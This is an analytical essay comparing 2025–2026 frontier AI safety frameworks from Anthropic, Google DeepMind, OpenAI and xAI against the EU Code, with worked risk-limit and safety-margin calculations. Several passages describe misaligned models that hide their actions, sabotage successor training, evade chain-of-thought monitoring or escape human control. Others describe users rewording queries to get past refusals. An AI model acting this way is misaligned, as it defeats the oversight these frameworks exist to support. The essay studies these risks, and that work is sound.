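Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July. The new policy no longer sets out a series of AI Safety Levels for future models. Anthropic found it too rigid to list specific controls for those models, so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. Anthropic recommends these arguments for the whole industry and sets out its own, more limited plans alongside them. Version 3.4, the July edition, has four thresholds.

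Two of the capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background produce known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a specialist the project would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

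In footnotes, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details leave less room for disagreement, although no company can test the threshold directly by having a team build a weapon. The three developers also measure biological help from different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. A model might therefore count as a larger step at one company than at another, because people in 2023 already had GPT-4. All three baselines stay fixed as new models are released, so the thresholds avoid the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little risk compared with the last but the total keeps growing.

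#### Thresholds that depend on use

Another of the four thresholds is for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what it is doing. It must also be plausible that the system could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic mainly has in mind models that help train and test their own successors.

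Only part of this definition describes the model's abilities, so Anthropic could take an unchanged model past the threshold by giving it wider access to the company's systems. This partly answers the objection from Ziosi and colleagues that capability thresholds leave out context. The definition should also be compatible with the Code, since it still includes capabilities. To apply such a threshold, though, the company has to keep track of how its staff use the model as well as test it before release.

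#### Measuring the pace of research

A model reaches the last threshold, for automated research, if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contributions.

The policy illustrates a doubled rate of progress with an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these improvements increase what the policy calls effective scale ninefold. At double the rate, developers would make two years' progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would double the yearly multiple but would not double the rate of progress.

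Even with this arithmetic, Anthropic has struggled to settle on a definition. The February edition referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it changed the definition again to cover cases where AI research would have slowed without AI tools. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of research and AI tools bring it back to normal, the tools have doubled the speed of research, but the model has not reached the threshold.

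Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace does not indicate. That is a defensible thing to measure but an odd way to define a capability, because whether a model reaches the threshold would depend on the supply of chips. Google DeepMind's threshold for research acceleration has a related problem. A model reaches it only if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" with a substantial effect, so the company can't confirm that a model is at the threshold until the acceleration has begun. Both companies pair this kind of threshold with one that describes what a model could do, and the second kind is easier to reconcile with the Code.

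#### Gaps in coverage

The four thresholds do not cover several of the Code's specified risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, cyber operations or manipulation. Before the rewrite, the policy's weapons threshold included nuclear and radiological weapons, and the policy listed cyber operations as a risk under evaluation. Judged by that policy alone, Anthropic's coverage is narrower in 2026 than it was in 2024.

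However, Anthropic uses separate documents where legal requirements go beyond that policy or differ from it. One is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. According to Anthropic's announcement, that framework has a tiered system for cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The list does not include harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not require developers to cover. The Code does require tiers for manipulation in the framework Anthropic gives the AI Office, but Anthropic need not publish that document in full.

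### The latest versions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has kept a single document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April, introduces two "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons and sits below the existing critical level. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid basic oversight and to work out the setting in which it is running. It replaces two exploratory levels for deceptive models in the previous version. The company had still been looking for suitable safeguards for one of those levels.

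A model reaches the stealth level if, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. This wording leads the company to act while it is still uncertain, which is sensible when a model might hide its abilities. But this judgment depends on the company's evaluators as well as on the model, because a more careful team might find a flaw in an argument that a less careful one accepts.

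OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has separate documents. It still uses the Preparedness Framework and has added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the public summary of its safety framework under the Code and its framework under Californian law. The new document has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It uses the Code's language, including "measurable thresholds", safety margins and a "systemic risk acceptance determination".

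The tiers themselves are less new, since for biology and chemistry, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels in practically the same words. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the newer document, systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The financial figure is at least a hundred times smaller, but OpenAI has not changed its description of a dangerous model to match.

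For biology, OpenAI could plausibly reply that helping a novice make a known pathogen is dangerous under either definition, and that there is no natural threshold just below that capability. The gap is harder to dismiss in cyber offence, because a criminal group could probably cause $1 billion of damage with a model that only made its existing attacks faster. Tier 1 includes both models no more useful than public websites and models that give "material technical assistance" with known methods of attack, so a model can become considerably more helpful to criminals without leaving the tier.

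The tiers for loss of control are even harder to measure. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. At Tier 3, the model is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping human control. A developer that finds no sign of evasion might therefore have a safe model or one at the top tier. To tell which, it would need indirect evidence, such as whether the model can hide a flaw in code when testers instruct it to. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

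The document has a heading for harmful manipulation but no tiers, although the Code requires them because manipulation is one of the four specified risks. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess this risk and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign also depends on fake accounts, money and an audience, which laboratory tests don't include. OpenAI also has no tiers specific to nuclear and radiological weapons, which it says outsiders cannot fully study without classified information.

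| Framework | Defined by capabilities? | Measurable? | Tier above the developer's models? | All four specified risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Partly; a figure for self-improvement | Not for cyber offence since GPT-6 Astra | No; persuasion removed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Mostly; some levels include expected harm | Less than in 2024 for cyber offence | Only one critical level each for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation | Yes; manipulation and misalignment exploratory |
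| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | Two steps for CBRN, one each for cyber offence and manipulation | Yes; manipulation exploratory |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Partly; two thresholds also depend on use or the pace of research | Partly; detailed definitions, no fixed tests | Yes for chemical and biological weapons | No; cyber offence and manipulation missing |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Partly; examples for each tier | Not for cyber offence since GPT-6 Astra | No tiers for manipulation |

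### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

The number of levels in a framework mattered little while models were far below the thresholds, but two models from September 2026 show why it matters.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. If a developer used these thresholds as its risk tiers, CB-2 would meet the Code's requirement for a tier that the model has not reached. The developer would also know to watch for signs that the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist.

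It is less certain how reliable the classification is. Anthropic can test a model on parts of the work, such as designing an agent or solving problems in its production, and ask experts how far the model would get with the rest. The experts' judgement then determines whether the model is classified as having reached the threshold. Anthropic also rewrote the definition of CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", four months before it classified Opus 5.5 as below that threshold. There is no sign that it changed the definition to accommodate a particular model, but a reader comparing Opus 5.5 with a model from early 2026 has to check which definition Anthropic used for each.

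CB-2 is also the highest threshold for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI is already in that position with cyber offence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. In September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at that level. A model with suitable tools meets the matching Tier 3 description in the Frontier Governance Framework if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. It also meets the description if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

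*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary on the framework's second version, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". OpenAI had a model at that level within 17 months. The commentary also pointed out that the High level depended on automation, although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work.

Neither the second version of the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework, as it stood in May 2026, has a Tier 4 for cyber risk, so neither has a level above the one Astra has reached. Measure 4.1 of the Code applies separately to each systemic risk, so OpenAI's top CBRN tier can't make up for the missing cyber tier. If OpenAI places Astra on the EU market, it needs to add that tier.

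OpenAI could perhaps have argued in early August that Astra had not reached Tier 3, since it was classifying the model as a precaution while the evidence was incomplete. That argument became much weaker once OpenAI named Astra a Critical model.

OpenAI may also have already added a tier in the full framework it gives the AI Office. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which would be an obvious time to add one.

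Without a higher tier, OpenAI's next model could be far better at hacking than Astra and still be at Tier 3. The framework would require the company to add safeguards if it found the residual risk too high, but the company would not have a new tier as a warning that the safeguards it chose for Astra might no longer be enough. The Code also requires a timeline estimate, but a developer cannot sensibly forecast when a model will enter a tier that the developer has not described.

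A useful Tier 4 will be difficult to write because Tier 3 already includes acting without human involvement and breaking into well-defended systems. OpenAI could define the new tier by scale, such as the ability to attack many power or water companies at once, faster than their staff can repair the flaws. It could also define the tier partly by propensity, as the Code allows, such as whether a model launches these attacks without being asked. In either case, OpenAI would need simulated networks that are harder to break into than those Astra has already mastered.

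A company could instead technically satisfy the rule by setting an absurdly high tier, such as a model that can disable every computer in the world. No model would reach that tier for a long time, so it would provide no warning before one became much more dangerous. The AI Office has grounds to reject such a tier because the Code requires tiers to be "appropriate". Google DeepMind may soon face the same task, since its framework has only one cyber level.

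## How a capability threshold can be tied to a level of risk

The Code requires a signatory to justify its claim that the way it uses its tiers keeps each risk acceptable. If OpenAI defined a Tier 4 for cyber offence, for example, it would have to explain why the tier starts where it does. It would need to show that a model just below the threshold poses an acceptable risk with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, and that a model above it does so once OpenAI has added the safeguards for the higher tier.

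By late 2025, developers had published little about how their capability thresholds relate to levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it set its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind mentioned "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons. Instead, it kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared with only a few organisations.

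### From a limit on harm to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. It would then build a risk model of the steps by which an AI system could lead to that harm, with an estimate for each step. It would run the model for increasingly capable systems and set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It would also use the model to choose safeguards that would bring the residual risk below the limit.

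Most of the hard estimation then happens in advance. When a new model is ready, the developer tests its capabilities, as it already does, and looks up which safeguards the model needs. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

This method would not always produce stricter thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold based only on the possibility of harm can be too low if, for example, the people who want to cause the harm have no access to the model.

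### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that terrorists try to release a certain pathogen five times a year, and that each successful release kills 10,000 people. A new model without safeguards would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by 0.2 percentage points. The expected addition is:

5 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year

The developer has set a limit of 10 added deaths a year, so it cannot release the model as it is. It then adds safeguards that remove 95% of the added risk. That leaves five added deaths a year, which is within the limit, so the developer can release the model.

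The developer can also work backwards from the risk limit to find its capability thresholds. A model without safeguards reaches the limit when it raises the chance of success by 0.02 points, which sets the first threshold. The 95% safeguards raise that figure to 0.4 points, so a second threshold belongs there, and models above it need stronger safeguards.

| Rise in the chance of success | Added deaths a year, no safeguards | Added deaths a year, 95% safeguards |
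|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 points | 100 | 5 |
| 0.4 points | 200 | 10 |
| 1 point | 500 | 25 |

The developer can also use the calculation to justify its choice of safeguards. In the example, safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would only just be enough, and 80% would be too little. Ziosi and colleagues point out that without a concrete harm scenario, developers find it harder to justify their safeguards or decide how strong to make them.

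The result depends on what the developer includes. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed without the model, and that the model's availability leads one more group a year to try. Expected deaths then rise from 500 (5 × 0.01 × 10,000) to 720 (6 × 0.012 × 10,000), an increase of 220. The same safeguards reduce that increase to 11, which is still too high for the model to meet the criterion.

No developer could measure these effects directly, even if it could ethically stage attacks. A standard trial would need more than 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%. So the developer has to express the threshold as something it can test, such as a score on a set of laboratory problems, and then argue that the score corresponds to that rise. That argument is probably the weakest part of the method.

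### Choosing the limit

Someone also has to choose the limit of 10 deaths. Koessler and colleagues begin with the limit's scope, because a limit that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter. The American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three, roughly their sum. An AI developer with a separate limit for each systemic risk would likewise have to add them up to judge the overall risk, as the Code requires.

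The period a limit covers also matters. Limiting harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but could leave out harm from a weapons project that takes several years. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

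Most regulators seem to have set the level by copying other industries or countries, but this gives little guidance for disasters because existing limits vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The hypothetical limit of 10 expected deaths a year would permit a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people. That is much laxer than the industrial limits, although they cover much narrower activities than the worldwide use of an AI model.

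Maritime regulators tried a more systematic method. They used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit, worked out the benefit for each death risked, and applied the same ratio to shipping. An AI company's revenue would be a poor measure of its benefit, because much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay the company.

### Arguments for and against numerical limits

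Like the operator of the chemical plant, a company that has set a limit of 10 deaths can't easily decide afterwards that 40 is also acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this as one reason to have a limit. They add that a limit obliges a company to act on risk estimates it might otherwise ignore.

Putting numbers on different risks also makes them easier to compare. A company that uses only capability thresholds may accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. Expected deaths provide a common unit, at least for risks that could kill people. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without setting a limit.

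Their main objection to numerical limits is that the estimates are unreliable. AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate a rate, and researchers don't have a good understanding of why the systems fail. A developer also has only part of the relevant knowledge. It knows what its model can do and how customers use it, but intelligence agencies know more about how many people want to build a weapon. In the worked example, the developer would largely be guessing the figure of five attempts a year.

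A company with a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, the developer could avoid adding any safeguards by reducing each of its three inputs by 54%. With 2.3 attempts, a rise of 0.092 points and 4,600 deaths per success, the total would fall from 100 to just under 10. The true values are so uncertain that no single change would look outrageous. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each step of an attack to a different assessor. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to manipulate the total.

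Some critics object that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for anyone to foresee, and that nobody holds an electricity company responsible for how its customers use electricity. Koessler and colleagues reply that a limit can leave out remote effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs. They think limits are most justified where a single event could do enormous damage and the developer supplies users directly.

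A company must also decide how much to value a human life, or the lives of future generations, before it can set a limit. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is hard but argue that companies already make such decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

They settle on a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about a model. The risk threshold should inform the decision without determining it. For instance, a company that exceeds the risk threshold might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. It could also keep a capability threshold that seems too high given its own risk estimates, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability has large benefits.

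Letting a company override its risk limit when it distrusts the estimate is sensible while estimates are poor. But it partly restores the freedom that the limit was meant to remove, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate of bioterrorism risk. The compromise would be stronger if the company had to explain each override in writing to someone who could object.

### The Oxford convening on risk tiers

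In June 2025, a month before the final Code, experts from government, companies, universities and civil society reached a view somewhat more favourable to numbers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had convened them, and *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Unlike the Code, the paper defines risk tiers by expected harm.

The memo ranks three ways to define a risk tier. It recommends that developers estimate likelihood and severity in numbers wherever they can. If those estimates are too uncertain, it recommends describing scenarios, with the complete disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower ones. It recommends using capabilities alone only as a last resort, where scenarios don't work either, but most companies started with that method.

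Meta's 2025 framework was an exception because it was built around scenarios. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario, and would withhold a model that gave significant help with one but did not uniquely enable it. This links the threshold to a particular harm, but Meta did not say how probable the harm would be, and it kept the scenarios' details secret for security reasons.

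Caputo and colleagues consider cyber offence the best candidate for numerical tiers because companies and governments already collect reports of cyberattacks, which provide a baseline. They also expect AI to break into poorly defended systems before well-defended ones, so small losses would warn of larger ones. The warning may be short if capabilities keep improving as quickly as they did before GPT-6 Astra. They are much less confident about numerical tiers for loss of control, because the possible outcomes vary so widely in severity.

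The experts also discussed two ways to choose safeguards for each tier. Under a "risk budget", a regulator or company sets the total risk allowed, and the developer picks any combination of safeguards that stays within it. If one filter reduces misuse by 10% for $500,000 and another does the same for half the price, the developer can buy the cheaper one. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues see a case for this while nobody can measure the effectiveness of safeguards well, especially for protection against theft of the model. The worked example uses a budget, so it depends on knowing that the safeguards remove 95% of the added risk.

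### Risk models for cyberattacks

Researchers have since tried the numerical modelling that the memo recommends. The most detailed public attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Murray and several of his co-authors also worked on the Oxford memo, so the paper and the memo are not independent endorsements of the method.

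The team built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success to give an expected yearly loss in money. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They first estimated the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and had a specialist check each baseline.

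To connect the risk to something a developer can measure, they then used scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and on a second test, BountyBench. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor at different scores, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. For the others, the team used language models to simulate the experts. The team asked these simulated experts to imagine that a given puzzle is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate how often attackers with that system would complete a given step. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), includes the question.

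In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk above the baseline. Across all nine, no single factor explained most of the increase, as AI helped attackers attack more often and succeed more often. A test of hacking skill mainly measures the chance that an attack succeeds, so a developer that based its capability threshold only on such a test would miss the extra risk from an AI system that lets the same criminals attack twice as many companies.

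Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their results show why. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged more as the puzzles became harder. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones, and this gap also widened with harder puzzles. The estimates are therefore least certain for the strongest systems, where a developer most needs them. A company that wanted a low figure could also get one by choosing simulated experts.

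An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered a single step, creating working malware, and put the chance of success without a language model at 25%. Experts estimated 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. The second range implies an increase of 15 to 40 points over the 25% baseline. If the other factors stay the same, one expert would therefore calculate nearly three times as much added risk as another from the same test result.

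### Risk models for biological and other weapons

For biological weapons, *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) comes closest to the arithmetic of the worked example. The method takes a language model's instructions for building a weapon and estimates the chance that each step would work if someone followed it. A program makes this estimate by comparing the step with the 20 most similar ones in its data. The method then weights success by the casualties expected from such a weapon, based on historical records.

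A modest error in the estimated success rate of each step can change the estimate for the whole attempt by a factor of three. If building a weapon takes ten independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, it succeeds about 11% of the time.

The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. The MOCET study bases its estimate of the rate of attacks on the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30. Hardly any mass murderers try to make a pathogen, so this is a very rough substitute. In the worked example, 30 attempts a year would cause 600 added deaths, and the 95% safeguards would reduce that to 30 deaths, three times the limit.

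Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at Nemesys Insights, focus on what a developer can observe. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they turn the usual wording of capability thresholds into criteria that a tester can fix in advance. For chemistry and biology, a "non-expert" is someone who has passed at least one relevant college course but has no degree in the subject. Attack scenarios must aim at 100 or more casualties. The model's help must exceed what people can get from public tools by a statistically significant and meaningful amount.

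They tested these criteria by having non-experts write attack plans. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Specialists then scored each plan's accuracy and completeness and estimated how likely it was to cause mass casualties, without knowing which group had written it. The specialists rated some of the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons.

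Good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans, which matters to anyone who sets thresholds by the quality of a model's answers. The evidence is weaker for revised plans than for new ones, because the group without the model did not return for a second day. Some of the improvement in the revised plans may therefore have come from the extra time.

The specialists' estimates in Gupta and colleagues' study supply one term in the worked example, the change a model makes to the chance that a plan causes mass casualties. A developer would still need the number of attempts, the expected deaths and a limit on risk. Without these, the study can show that a model gives material help but not whether the resulting risk is too high. That depends partly on the weapon, since a small increase in the chance of success might be intolerable if many people are trying to build it, and a large one might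 matter little if its materials are almost impossible to get.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI did publish numbers, and in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, it called them "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". These were its limits of one in 20 for answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries and one in two for dishonesty on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

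xAI's limit of one in 20 does not imply the 95% reduction in the worked example, because a user who is refused can reword the question and try again. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries, which is within xAI's limit, and a terrorist needs one particular answer. If each rewording has an independent 4% chance of success, the terrorist has an 87% chance of getting the answer within 50 attempts. On these assumptions, the safeguard would leave about 87 of the 100 added deaths, and the model would fail by a wide margin. Real refusals are not independent, and a company may ban a user who keeps asking, but xAI would have had to make an argument of this kind to connect its limit to harm.

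The framework did name a level of harm, focusing on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. However, it did not explain how an answer rate of one in 20 would keep the risk of such an event low. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced this description with the one in Californian law, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Both numerical limits stayed the same. If xAI had derived the limits from the level of harm, it would have had to recalculate them or explain why the change made no difference.

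The limit on dishonesty is even harder to connect to a disaster. AI Lab Watch's blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* goes a little too far in saying that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system works against the people who control it. A model that readily lies under pressure might also lie about its own actions. But xAI gave no reason why the risk should become unacceptable at a dishonesty rate of 50%.

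An earlier plan would have limited capability directly. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, had a threshold of "X%" on a test of practical virology, with 15% as an example. It also gave the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%, and the score of the best language model, 35.4%, so readers could at least have compared such a limit with human skill. Because the best models already scored far above 15%, xAI would have had to limit the virology knowledge that its own models contained or disclosed.

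Developers can easily report how often a model complies with harmful requests, but the result can depend heavily on the test. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported a compliance rate of zero in ordinary chat and at most 2% when users tried to get around the safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks using software tools, the rate was 30%. None of these is the test behind the limit of one in 20, so the results don't show whether Grok met it. A developer needs a harm scenario to know which test matters.

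xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, no longer contains either limit. xAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, reviews its risk tiers and applies safety margins, much as the Code requires. The public document doesn't specify any of the tiers. The copy that xAI gives the AI Office may specify them, but outsiders can no longer run MASK on a Grok model and compare the result with a published limit.

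## Safety margins

A developer's best estimate of a risk can be too low, so a model whose estimated risk is just within a limit may actually exceed it. Engineers allow for such errors by adding a safety margin. Lift cables, for instance, can hold several times the weight the lift is meant to carry.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer's margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests understate what it can already do, or that the safeguards fail. To judge how inaccurate its tests could be, a developer can look at the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", an example the Code gives. A company that has had to move two models into a higher tier after release should leave a wider margin than one whose classifications have not needed correction.

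### The margin in the worked example

In the invented example, safeguards that remove 95% of the added risk cut 100 added deaths a year to 5, within the limit of 10. Suppose the developer's testers think the safeguards might remove only 80%. That would leave 20 deaths a year, twice the limit, and the model would fail.

For the model to pass with a margin, even the lowest plausible figure for the safeguards has to be at least 90%:

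100 × (1 − 0.90) = 10 deaths a year

Small errors matter a great deal here. If safeguards stop 90% of the risk instead of 95%, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 10%, which doubles the number of deaths.

The developer can estimate the lowest plausible figure by attacking its own safeguards. If two of 40 attempts succeed, the safeguards have stopped 95% of them, but with so few attempts the true rate could easily be as low as 85%, so the model fails. If ten of 200 attempts succeed, the observed rate is still 95%, but the lower bound rises to about 92% and the model passes. (Both bounds use a one-sided 95% confidence level.) This calculation assumes that real attackers behave like the testers. An attacker who uses a method the testers never tried may do much better, and more attempts with the old methods would not reveal that weakness.

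The developer can treat the other two problems the same way. The table covers cases where the tests missed half of the added risk, where the model becomes dangerous enough before the next assessment to increase the deaths it adds by half, and where both happen.

| Assumption | Added deaths a year, no safeguards | With 95% safeguards | With 80% safeguards | Effectiveness needed to meet the limit |
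|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment is right | 100 | 5 | 20 | 90% |
| The model improves | 150 | 7.5 | 30 | 93.3% |
| The tests missed half the risk | 200 | 10 | 40 | 95% |
| Both | 300 | 15 | 60 | 96.7% |

If both happen, the model exceeds the limit even though the safeguards work as well as the developer expected. A margin that accounts only for safeguards working worse than expected would therefore be too small.

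Large errors of all three kinds are unlikely to coincide, and a developer that assumed they would might never release a useful model. It could instead estimate how likely each error is and require, say, a 95% chance that the residual risk is within the limit. The Code would allow either method. Since the developer has to describe its margins in the Model Report, the AI Office can at least ask which assumptions it made.

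A company that has not set a limit on harm cannot do this calculation. The frameworks from before 2025 set no such limit, and they mostly used computing power when they gave figures for a buffer or for how often to test.

### Buffers and testing intervals before 2025

Anthropic's September 2023 policy had the most explicit buffer. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. A company that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods increases its effective compute fourfold.

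Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a buffer large enough that a model that only just triggered the tests would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. It would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and software tools.

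A model that falls just short of triggering the tests may grow fourfold before the next round. That would use up most of the sixfold buffer but leave a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4), which Anthropic could use to continue training while the testers worked.

Anthropic later estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024. Computing power accounted for a factor of 4.2, better algorithms for 2.8, and improvements after initial training for 3. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about six months and a fourfold interval a little under five. The growth rate is an average for the industry's best models, however, and a single company can achieve a fourfold or sixfold increase in one large training run.

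OpenAI chose a shorter interval, promising to test its frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training (quoted in thezvi, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). At Anthropic's estimated pace, that would mean a test about every ten weeks.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, had the longest compute interval of the three. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned "early warning" tests to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round. The company promised an adequate buffer but did not specify its size. Because effective compute could grow sixfold between tests, the buffer would have had to cover at least a sixfold increase, and more if Google DeepMind wanted to keep training during the tests, as Anthropic did.

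Anthropic's policy also let the company replace tests that left too large a buffer. If the tests gave a warning before the company had prepared the safeguards, it would pause training and investigate. If it then found that the real buffer was more than sixfold and that the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests, amend the policy and continue training. This is reasonable if the tests were too strict, but a company in the middle of an expensive training run has a strong incentive to conclude that they were, and no outsider had to agree.

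### What testing intervals don't cover

Frequent testing limits how much a model can improve between tests. It helps much less when a test understates the model's ability, because repeating the test mostly repeats the error. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a network without giving it the software a hacker would use. If the model fails for lack of that software, it may fail the next test for the same reason, even if it has become more capable.

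Anthropic's sixfold buffer could absorb some of this error, but it also has to cover the model's growth between tests. Suppose a skilled attacker could improve the model as much as a threefold increase in effective compute would, and the testers missed this. Only a twofold buffer (6 ÷ 3) would then be left at the start of the interval. The next test is not due until effective compute has grown fourfold, so the model could pass the dangerous level before that test.

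The developers had separate rules for abilities that appear only after further work on a model. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if further work could make it so for less than 1% of what it cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers would have to consider what fine-tuning and other improvements could achieve for less than $1 million. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out plans to test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, so that the results reflected the "worst known case". This is stricter than testing the product as customers see it, but the results would still leave out any gains from methods that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

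Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could "truly upper-bound the capabilities" of such models. If it learned after release that testers had underestimated a model, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. It expected its safety buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases, an expectation that is justified only if the underestimate is smaller than the buffer.

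Testing at intervals based on computing power is a poor way to check whether safeguards still work. A filter can stop 95% of attacks on the day of release and far fewer a month later if users share a way around it. That drop would not trigger a new test, because the model has not changed and its compute has not increased.

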